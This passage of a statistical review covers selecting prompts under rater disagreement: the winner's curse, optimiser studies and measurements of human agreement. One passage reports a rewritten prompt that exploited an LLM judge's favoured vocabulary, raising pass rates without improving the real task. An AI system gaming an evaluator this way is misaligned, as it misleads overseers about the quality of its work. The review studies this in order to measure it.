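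The formula also assumes a normal distribution. A few terrible prompts can inflate the variance in quality even when the good prompts are almost equal, and the formula then overestimates the winner's quality. Hu and Tang found this pattern in their own runs.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the top-scoring prompt magnifies rating error even when the ratings are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest, such as an analyst choosing between business projects, should expect the result to fall short of the estimate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) applies the same idea to prompts. It explains that people usually keep a separate test set so that a model cannot learn the answers. The model learns nothing when a team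 only compares prompts, but the chosen prompt's score is still too high if it comes from the data used to choose it.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options have the same true value, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then on average 0.85 too high. This overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They corrected their figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.54 too high, not 0.22. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. For the team's single rater with 100 ratings per prompt, preference and noise together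 have a standard deviation of 5 points. If three prompts have true scores five points apart, the winner's score will therefore be about 2.7 points too high on average.

Their Bayesian remedy moves each estimate towards what the decision-maker would have expected beforehand, with a larger adjustment for noisier estimates. For the support team, that means multiplying each prompt's distance from the average by the share of variance due to quality. If all the prompts have the same number of ratings, this corrects the scores without changing their order. If the numbers differ, it can change which prompt scores highest. Suppose a rater has judged 20 answers from a new prompt, which scores 12 points above average, and 400 answers from an older one, which scores 8 points above. After the adjustment, the new prompt's expected true advantage over the average is 1.1 points and the older one's is 3.3,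 so the team should keep the older prompt.

This correction needs an estimate of how much the prompts truly differ, and a team with 16 scores can only estimate that roughly.

### Random mistakes and mistakes that favour a prompt

With pass/fail verdicts, the effect of random mistakes is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose a share a of a prompt's answers deserve to pass, and a rater flips each verdict with probability r, whichever prompt the answer came from. The observed pass rate is then

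a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + (1 − 2r)a.

The r at the front is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect the gap between two prompts, which is multiplied by 1 − 2r. This is why flipping 5% of verdicts turned a gap of ten points into nine in the earlier example. If 20% flip, the two prompts that should get 90 and 80 passes will get 74 and 68 on average, a gap of six. The better prompt stays ahead on average as long as the rater is wrong less than half the time.

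Flips also make the worse prompt more likely to score higher by chance, because they narrow the gap between the two scores without reducing the noise. With 100 answers from each prompt and independent verdicts, the worse prompt scores higher about 2% of the time if no verdicts flip and about 17% of the time if a fifth of them do. The team would need about 455 answers from each prompt to get back to 2%.

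The gap between two prompts' average scores also shrinks when a rater makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a rater wrongly fails a share f of good answers and wrongly passes a share g of bad ones, the gap is multiplied by 1 − f − g on average. A rater who is much too strict or much too lenient makes the prompts harder to tell apart, but does not on average prefer the wrong one.

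Rating errors reverse the order of two prompts on average only if they affect one prompt more than the other. Suppose two prompts deserve 80 and 75 passes, but the rater has a specific preference against answers that sound curt and wrongly fails a tenth of the first prompt's good answers for that reason. The first prompt then gets 72 passes and ranks below the second, which still has 75.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same distinction for automatic evaluators. An evaluator that adds a constant to every score ranks outputs exactly as a perfect one would, so optimising against it does no harm. But optimising against one that gives higher scores to certain vocabulary can raise scores without improving the outputs. In one production case, a rewritten prompt used terms that an LLM judge scored higher, and the share of outputs whose reasoning the judge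 passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Some optimisers use labels both to write prompts and to choose among them, and wrong labels may matter less in the writing than in the choosing. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an optimiser wrong answers to learn from. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. They showed the model its own answer beside a false "correct" one, and it rewrote the prompt accordingly. Across the three tasks, test accuracy was not significantly lower than with prompts written from correct answers. Their explanation is that the rewriting mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping to a length limit, and seldom draws on any one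 question.

In those tests, the answers used to choose between prompts were correct. When Melcer and colleagues made these wrong as well, accuracy fell significantly on the arithmetic task with one of the two rewriting methods. This is weak evidence because the test was exploratory and had only five runs per condition. The tests that found no significant effect for optimisers with a selection step had equally few runs, so they could have missed a large one. The fall in accuracy is still consistent with selection magnifying rating error, since a program that picks the highest score counts every label, including obviously wrong ones that a rewriting model can ignore.

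### What happens inside prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang tested the winner's curse directly. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 intents (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each round the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The program scored these on a selection set and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. Most runs lasted 20 rounds and used the same selection set throughout. Another 600 items, held out from selection, gave a much better estimate of each final instruction's accuracy.

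In the main study, which Hu and Tang planned in writing before the first run, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on a 16-item selection set than on held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The most discouraging result came from the bank messages, which are the closest match to the support team's work. With 16 selection items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

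This is partly because most rewrites made the instruction worse. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection items, the top-scoring candidate's real advantage over the others in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. The formula for the true share predicted these fractions with an average error of about 0.06, or 0.03 when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of effects. That is good agreement, but they took the formula's inputs from the same runs.

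Established optimisers had the same problem. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with 16 validation items. On TREC its validation score rose by 38.8 points, and held-out accuracy by 19.2. On Banking77 the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. With 256 items, the two gains differed by at most three points. When they started GEPA from a prompt that was already good, 16 validation items showed an improvement of 25 points on both tasks, and the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Teams usually start from a decent prompt, so these last numbers may be the most relevant. (Agrawal and colleagues reported GEPA's accuracy on separate test sets, so their published results do not have this bias.)

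A larger selection set made the scores more accurate, but it did not always lead to a better prompt. In the main study, going from 16 items to 256 raised the real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K it made no clear difference. MIPROv2 did better on TREC with 256 items (11.4 points against 5.8). GEPA did not, apparently because scoring each prompt on fewer items let it try far more prompts within the same budget (91 with 16 items, against nine with 256).

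Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, and none beat keeping the prompt with the highest score. The first required a statistically significant improvement, the second chose a prompt on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half, and the third was a Bayesian rule that used results from a pilot run. In results pooled over the four main settings with 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind and the split-half rule 1.6 points behind, differences that chance could explain. The significance test did much worse on TREC, where it finished 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger, because it rejected real improvements along with false ones.

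The Bayesian rule helped with single decisions on fresh items but failed over whole runs. Hu and Tang suggest this is because reusing a selection set already provides a crude safeguard. A prompt that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score to replace it, which blocks many bad rewrites and perhaps some good ones. Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism, but in one small exploratory comparison, drawing a new selection set every round led to more replacements and a smaller final gain.

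A separate check on the result did work. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop used. The remaining error is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points, so the check can detect a grossly inflated score but cannot confirm a small improvement. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

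In these experiments, a program scored every output by comparing it with a fixed answer, so the results are evidence about selection from small samples, not about disagreement among raters. Mistakes by human raters would add noise, which the formula implies would worsen the winner's curse. Rater preference would add an error that Hu and Tang's held-out items could not reveal, because the same scoring rule applied to both sets.

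The evaluation in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) is somewhat closer to human rating, since LLM judges did most of the quality scoring of the system's cited reports. GEPA chose a prompt using 24 validation tasks. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on those tasks and by 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics. In two further runs, the gains were 0.290 and 0.147 on the validation tasks, and 0.130 and 0.112 respectively on the held-out tasks.

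Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection from a small sample with a noisy judge. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers to the training questions, but when they tested the prompt on those same questions, it gained only 0.090, about the same as on unfamiliar topics, so the memorised answers had contributed almost nothing. The size of the gap also varied almost fivefold over the three runs, which is easier to explain by luck than by a steady effect of memorisation.

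The case that selection causes the gap between validation and held-out gains is reasonable but indirect, and another of their experiments shows that judge noise cannot be the only cause. When they had the judge score every output three times and used the average, the gap did not shrink (0.049, against 0.043 with single scoring, over two runs each). Repeated scoring removes only the judge's inconsistency. It does not remove the error that comes from using 24 particular tasks, just as having five people rate the same 100 answers does not remove the error that comes from using those answers.

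### When a wrong choice costs little

When the prompts are nearly equal in quality, the winner's lead is mostly luck, but picking the wrong prompt does little harm. Suppose the true quality of the 16 prompts has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, with the same single rater and 100 ratings per prompt. The winner's expected lead over the average prompt is 8.9 points, of which only 0.1 reflects a real difference in quality. The best prompt is only about 0.9 points better than average, so the team loses about 0.8 points by not finding it. With the original standard deviation of 3 points, it loses 2.6.

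Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this loss, often called selection regret. They studied prompts for classifying text across different groups, such as toxic comments in six languages, and judged each prompt by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. For each of 12 optimisation runs, they compared the prompt the optimiser returned with the others it had tried and discarded. On the same test examples, the best prompt in each run beat the returned one by 2.1 points on average. That figure is itself inflated by the winner's curse, because they picked the best prompt by its score on those examples. When they picked it on one half of the test set and measured it on the other, the regret was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +1.1.

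They had predicted a regret of at least two points. The result covers one task and one model and cannot rule out a loss of about a point. The most likely explanation is that the optimiser's candidates were practically equivalent. If so, the result is not evidence that selection is safe when prompts really differ. Human annotators supplied the labels, but each example had a single fixed label, so this study does not test rater disagreement either.

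The top-scoring prompt's lead can be checked at no extra cost by comparing it with the lead that chance alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov did this by resampling their test examples. On a set of English comments, the best of 36 prompts beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 that the best of 36 equally good prompts would gain on average. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points against a chance level of 1.4, so luck is an unlikely explanation. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) made a similar comparison for GEPA with 100 validation items. A gain of 1.3 points on questions that require several documents was below the chance median of 2.6, but a gain of 6.0 points on maths problems exceeded 95% of chance results, and that prompt also did better on a held-out test.

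An improvement that beats chance still may not be general. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped the group that had originally done worst, then ran them unchanged on two other language models. None of the gains held up, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Chance in selection would make a gain shrink towards zero on retesting but would not turn it into a clear loss, so these prompts had probably adapted to the quirks of one model. A prompt could adapt to one rater's quirks in the same way. An experiment that tunes prompts to one rater's labels and tests them on another's can detect this.

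### Who should rate the held-out answers

The support team could check its winner on new questions, but the result depends on who rates the answers. Wahi notes that new inputs can reveal that a prompt has adapted to particular cases, but a second evaluator is needed to reveal that it has adapted to the first. In the example with one rater and 100 ratings per prompt, the winner led by 10.3 points. If the same rater judges its answers to new questions, the expected lead falls to about 5.5 points, because new questions remove the effect of luck but not of the rater's taste. If new raters judge the answers, the expected lead is 2.7 points. A team that changes only the questions would therefore think the lead is about twice its real size.

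Checking the winning prompt's lead takes more than one new rater, because each rater has different tastes. Suppose one new rater judges 64 answers from the winner and 64 from an average prompt. The estimated difference is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 8 points, three times the winner's lead of 2.7 points. With five new raters and 500 ratings for each prompt, the standard deviation is still about 3 points. When the lead is this small, a held-out check of this size can correct an inflated claim, but it cannot establish that the winner is better than an average prompt.

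## Measurements of how much raters disagree about model outputs

The amounts of severity, preference and noise in the support team's example were mostly assumptions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured disagreement among real raters, usually on single outputs or single criteria. None of them had people choose between prompts, so they measure how far raters differ but not whether the differences change which prompt is chosen.

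### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing language models. Physicians marked whether the models' responses met written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Because about 77% of cases passed, this corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.36.

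Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance of the verdicts into three parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The criterion share comes from responses meeting some criteria more often than others. The physician share reflects only differences in how strict the physicians are overall. If one physician prefers cautious responses and another prefers direct ones, they may still have the same pass rate, in which case their difference falls entirely in the residual. The 2.4% physician share therefore doesn't show that the choice of rater hardly matters.

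Even severity, at 2.4%, is a bigger problem than it looks. The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in physicians' pass rates, somewhat more than the 5 points assumed for the support team. If the residuals are independent, severity contributes almost three times as much variance as the residual to the average of 100 verdicts from one physician. This matters when a team gives each prompt to a different rater.

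Only part of the residual is disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as physicians' particular reactions to particular cases plus their momentary inconsistency. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also includes real differences between responses that both physicians saw in the same way. A rough correction using the disagreement rate attributes about 22% of the total variance to these agreed differences and about 60% to preference and noise together.

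These data cannot split the 60% any further, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physician graders, so nearly every dispute is one against one, and no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that noise might account for 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on a study of a rather different task, in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

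Two studies asked people to judge the same model outputs twice, with different results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called their preferred response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though the sample is too small to be sure of that difference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were stable when they saw the pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. They still disagreed with each other, more about meaning than about form, which suggests consistent differences between people.

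### Which cases physicians disagreed about

Most of the features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested barely predicted disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Which criterion was being judged explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and a model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance.

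The quality of the response mattered more. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by pass rate and found that physicians disagreed most about borderline responses. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases when the pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% when it was below 50%. Some of this is arithmetic, because a response that almost everyone passes leaves little room for disagreement. When the quality measure left out the case being judged, quality explained only about 3% of the variation. The evidence that physicians also agree about clearly bad responses is weaker, because it comes from the shape of a fitted curve, and physicians still disagreed a lot about the group with the lowest pass rates.

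Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| True medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

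Physicians may easily agree that a response should admit the evidence is mixed, but find it harder to agree on what it should do when the patient has left out their age or medication. The comparison does not adjust for the criteria the physicians applied, so differences in criteria could explain some of the gap. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

The support team has the same problem with customers who write only "it doesn't work". Adding the missing details to the test questions would probably make its raters agree more often, but real customers will keep sending vague messages, and a prompt chosen without testing it on such messages may handle them badly.

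### Work products, conversations and factual checks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare models' work with a human professional's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The graders worked in the relevant occupation, did not know who or what had produced each piece of work, and spent over an hour on average on each comparison. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one called a tie. Graders who chose at random and never called ties would agree 50% of the time.

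Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, built UPHELD, a dataset of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Language models suggested the next line at each turn. Five annotators compared every suggestion with the writer's line for content and style, and marked whether it was a reasonable reply. Their mean Cohen's kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same score on about a quarter of the items.

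Raters agreed almost completely, by contrast, in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts and scans. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently graded one model's work against a list of pass/fail criteria. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996. The criteria stated exactly what to look for, such as a computed value with its tolerance or a required field. Singh and colleagues used only criteria with high weights and removed some redundant passes, so the figure may not apply to the other criteria. It is still surprisingly high, since it leaves almost no room for careless mistakes.

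In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two separate groups of physicians apply 30 criteria to each of 2,750 responses to Chinese medical questions. They report macro-F1, which for two sets of pass/fail verdicts is the average of specific agreement on passes and on fails. It ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the 11 models that wrote the responses.

| Study | Verdict | Raters per item | Statistic | Result |
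|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Criterion met or not | Usually 2 | Cases with a split verdict | 22.5% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Better, worse or tie | 3 | Agreement, half credit for ties | 71% |
| Subasic and colleagues | Scores for content, style and reasonableness | 5 | Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.33 |
| Singh and colleagues | Criterion met or not | 3 | Pairwise agreement | 99.8% |
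| Zheng and colleagues | Criterion met or not | 1 from each of 2 groups | Macro-F1 | 0.706 to 0.837 |

### Why the results cannot be ranked

The same ratings can produce very different agreement figures depending on how agreement is counted, so the figures in the last column of this table can't be ranked against each other. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people agreed 44.0% of the time if only identical answers count as agreement, and 90.0% of the time if everything except directly opposite answers counts. Giving half credit when only one of them called a tie, as GDPval does, would make the figure 67%.

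Agreement percentages with the same definition can also mislead. The physicians in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed on roughly 77% of verdicts, almost exactly the rate in HealthBench. But they passed only about half of the criteria, so their kappa would be around 0.54, compared with 0.36 for HealthBench. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme example of this prevalence effect. On one question, two annotators agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. On another, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.

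Measured agreement also depends on the number of raters. The two raters who each misjudged 8% of answers agreed on 85% of them, but five such raters would be unanimous on only 66%. Averaging raters' scores, however, raises measured reliability. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for the mean of nine annotators' scores on 300 responses, while *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater's scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of nine raters like those in the second study would reach 0.90 to 0.92, and a single annotator from the first would reach about 0.97. The nine annotators did agree much more closely, but comparing only averages would make the difference look small.

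### What separates high agreement from low

How much raters disagree depends partly on the question they are asked. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed ratings of summaries of what pieces of computer code do. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for whether a summary covered the content adequately, 0.52 for whether it was concise and 0.50 for whether it was fluent. The summaries and raters were the same for all three questions, so the kind of task cannot explain the difference.

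Precise criteria probably explain much of the gap between the 99.8% agreement in Singh and colleagues' study and the 77.5% in HealthBench. Both studies had experts give pass/fail verdicts on written criteria, but checking a number against its tolerance is much easier than deciding whether a response hedges enough. The small effect of the criterion within HealthBench seems to contradict this. However, that analysis covered only 34 criteria, most of which called for a value judgement, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not compare vague criteria with a large set of factual ones.

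The ICC also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality, even if the raters are equally careful. Suppose each rater's scores on a five-point scale contain an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the ICC is 0.85. If it has a standard deviation of 0.4, the ICC is 0.39. Prompt optimisation tends to reduce this variation as the team discards the worst prompts.

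The measurements partly fit this account. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Subasic and colleagues found the highest agreement on two kinds of easy item they had included, random replies and close paraphrases of the writer's own line. Agreement hardly varied among the real models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

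Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that how explicit a response is may matter more than how good it is. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on their benchmark and Grok 4.1 Fast the lowest, and the physicians agreed well about both. They agreed least about Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The disputed responses were often broadly plausible but only implied a key point, such as when to seek emergency care. (Different numbers of physicians graded different models, so some of this variation may come from the graders.)

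### How one coefficient hides contested items

A single coefficient for a whole dataset can cover both easy and heavily disputed items. In one of He and colleagues' datasets, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. The raters scored from 0 to 4 how well each message explained why the programmer made the change. Alpha was 0.69, which Krippendorff would accept for tentative conclusions. He and colleagues then sorted the messages by the gap between each message's highest and lowest scores.

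| Gap between highest and lowest score | Share of messages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.00 |
| One point | 29% | 0.83 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.40 |

Alpha necessarily falls from the top of the table to the bottom, because the messages are grouped by how much the raters disagreed. The group sizes are more informative. On half of the messages, at least two of the six raters were two or more points apart on a five-point scale, which cannot be inferred from the overall alpha of 0.69.

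Disagreement of this kind can also make an LLM judge seem better than people. The usual test measures how well the judge agrees with a pooled label, such as the median of the human scores, and compares that with how well the humans agree with each other. This favours the judge, because pooling removes much of the individual raters' error from the label, while each human is compared with other individuals, whose scores still contain that error. On the commit messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.75, and the humans' agreement with each other was 0.69.

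He and colleagues therefore gave the humans the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the other five. Human agreement rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's. On the contested half of the messages, where GPT-4's lead had looked much larger (0.63 against 0.40), the matched comparison raised the human figure to 0.57, and chance could explain the remaining gap. Classical test theory predicts a rise of about this size. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.40, one rater's scores will correlate at about 0.55 with the mean of five others.

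Selecting contested items creates another bias. On the code summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, human agreement was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. Human agreement was bound to be low because He and colleagues had selected these summaries for human disagreement. To measure the effect, they put a human in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. That human also beat the baseline, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo under the same rules.

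Across all items, the original studies' best judges scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion, though the difference was not significant for code readability. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently improve on them. A support team that checks a judge against its raters' majority verdict should also check each rater against the majority of the others. Otherwise, a judge that is no better than the average rater may look like the best one.

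### What remains when the weak prompts are gone

Early improvements to a prompt often remove faults that anyone can see. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 put stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. They wrote a prompt telling it to check its layouts by looking at images of the pages. The squares disappeared, and experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. Raters are unlikely to disagree about such obvious faults, but once every remaining prompt avoids them, the prompts will differ mostly in their borderline outputs.

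In a pilot study by Subasic and colleagues, annotators struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the final version asked only whether a reply was reasonable. That question was easier, but every real model scored above 80% on it, so it did little to separate them. A support team could similarly raise agreement among its raters by using simpler criteria and end up with several prompts whose outputs nearly all pass.

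Suppose the support team is choosing between its last two prompts. On 75 of the 100 questions, both prompts' answers clearly pass, and on five, both clearly fail. On the other 20, both answers are borderline, and each rater passes half of them at random. Two raters will agree on about 90% of the answers, with a kappa of about 0.61, but all of their agreement above chance comes from the 80 clear questions, on which the prompts do equally well. One rater's scores for the two prompts will typically differ by two or three points by chance. If raters have consistent tastes in borderline answers, the gap could be much larger, as it was for prompts X and Y.

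This example is deliberately extreme, and no study here measured how often real finalists resemble it. A better prompt could also make answers more explicit, leaving fewer of them borderline, as the physicians' high agreement about GPT-5.2 suggests. The team can check whether its own finalists resemble the example by taking the questions where one rater passed one finalist's answer and failed the other's, and counting how often a second rater favoured the same prompt. In the example, the second rater would favour the other prompt just as often.

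## Resampling studies of whether disagreement changes the winner

Raters can disagree about a fifth of all answers and still rank the same prompt first. The most direct way to test whether disagreement changes the winner is to have a second panel rate everything again, but few teams can afford that. Resampling is cheaper. Researchers take a dataset with several ratings per item, simulate many smaller studies by randomly drawing raters and items from it, and count how often the same candidate scores highest.

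Most of the studies below compared translation systems, search engines or text classifiers. They show how disagreement affects a ranking of separate systems, which is only one step between rating outputs and choosing a prompt.

### Redrawing the raters and the items

Suppose five people on the support team have each judged all 1,600 answers. A program draws 100 questions at random, allowing repeats, picks one of the five raters for each question, and scores the 16 prompts. It does this 1,000 times. If one prompt wins 900 of these simulations, the choice hardly depends on which rater judged which question. If the most frequent winner comes first only 300 times, the team has learned little about which prompt is best.

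The program can also redraw only the raters and keep the questions fixed, or the reverse, to see which changes the winner more often. If it draws one panel of raters for each simulated study, a strict or opinionated rater affects the whole study, as would happen with real people. Drawing a rater separately for each question instead gives every simulated study a similar mix of preferences.

Resampling can only reuse the raters already in a study. If all five raters in a study prefer long answers, every simulated panel will too, and the prompt that produces the longest answers may win every time.

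### What a high rank correlation can hide

The classic result comes from research on search engines. The US standards agency NIST runs workshops called TREC, for which assessors judge whether documents are relevant to a query. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) ranked the same search systems using different sets of judgements. The judgements differed substantially, but the rankings were very highly correlated. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes that only a few studies have repeated this kind of check, because collecting extra judgements is expensive.

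This is good evidence that disagreement about items need not change a ranking much, but weaker evidence that it leaves first place unchanged. Researchers often compare rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They often treat two rankings as practically equivalent if tau is 0.9 or more, but tau can be that high even when the winner changes. With 16 prompts there are 120 pairs. If the best prompt drops to seventh place while the others keep their order, only six pairs change, and tau is exactly 0.90. If only the top two swap places, tau is 0.98.

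### Translation systems and the stable ranking probability

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The translation systems date from a 2022 competition, but the ratings are still unusually useful because there are nearly 140,000 of them, each for one short segment of text, and three people judged every document.

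| | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Systems compared | 15 | 13 |
| Raters in the study | 7 | 6 |
| Raters per document | 3 | 3 |
| Kendall's tau between two raters, one document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Kendall's tau between two raters, all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

A tau of 0.29 means two raters ordered more than a third of the pairs of systems differently, ignoring ties. At 0.85, they reversed only 7% or 8% of them. The Chinese raters therefore disagreed more than the German raters about single documents but less about the overall ranking. Riley and colleagues attribute this to noisier judgements of single documents by raters who broadly agreed about the systems. The study design probably also contributed. Two Chinese raters who worked on the same material shared about 90 documents, compared with only about 25 or 50 for two German raters, and random differences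 are more likely to cancel out over more documents.

Riley and colleagues compared study designs by simulating hundreds of studies for each one and calculating the stable ranking probability. This is the share of ordered pairs of studies with the same design in which the second study confirms the first. To do so, the second study must put every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order, whether or not its own differences are statistically significant, so a single reversal counts as failure. They wanted a strict measure because many of the systems were so far apart that almost any study could separate them, and these easy pairs dominated measures such as the average tau.

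Stable ranking probability can be high even when the choice between prompts is arbitrary. If the first study finds no significant differences, the second has nothing to contradict, so the pair of studies counts as stable. When two prompts are equally good and the test has the usual 5% error rate, about 95% of first studies will find no difference, and the second study will agree by chance with half of the rest. The stable ranking probability is then about 0.975, even though each prompt is equally likely to score higher. A team choosing between two close prompts would learn more by counting how often each one scores higher.

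### Who should rate which outputs

Riley and colleagues compared three ways to divide outputs among raters: assigning them at random, giving each rater equal numbers from every system, and having the same rater judge every system's output for a given document. Their clearest result was that the third generally worked best. For English to German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with random assignment.

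In the support team's case, whoever gets question 17 judges all 16 answers to it, so that rater's severity cancels out. Giving each rater equal numbers of answers from every prompt also cancels a rater's overall severity, but not severity that depends on the question. For example, a rater who used to handle refunds may be strict only about refund questions, and so mark down the prompts whose refund answers they happen to get.

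(The simulation shows only the statistical benefit. The translators had in fact judged every system's version of each document, so it can't show whether people rate differently when they see all the versions.)

The evidence on workloads is mixed. Rankings were more stable in the German data when every rater did an equal share, but in the Chinese data when a few raters rated most of the documents. Riley and colleagues point to the pattern in the table, where the Chinese raters nearly agreed on the overall order. Any one of them, they argue, would reach much the same ranking given enough documents, whereas splitting the documents gave each rater a small and noisy portion. They still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise. That seems right for a team that doesn't know whether its raters agree about the prompts, because equal shares limit how far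 one person's taste can decide the winner.

Adjusting the scores afterwards helped less consistently. The best method subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores, then divided the result by the spread of those scores. It made the largest difference in studies that had assigned outputs at random or divided the work very unevenly. It fails when a different rater scored each prompt, because subtracting the rater's average also subtracts the prompt's, which leaves every prompt with the same average score.

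Riley and colleagues compared rating each document once with rating half as many documents twice, which takes the same number of ratings. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings. This fits the algebra of the winner's lead, in which a second rating of the same answer does not reduce the chance variation from the team's choice of questions. They recommend one rating per item, but six or seven people shared the work in their study, so the recommendation does not extend to using a single rater.

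These simulated studies overlap more than real repeats would. If each document has three ratings and each simulated study draws one of them, two studies of the same documents will share about a third of their ratings. Rankings would probably be less stable with new raters.

### Why other studies call for dozens of ratings per item

Several papers seem to recommend collecting more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) concludes that five to ten are too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 may be worthwhile even if the team has to use fewer items.

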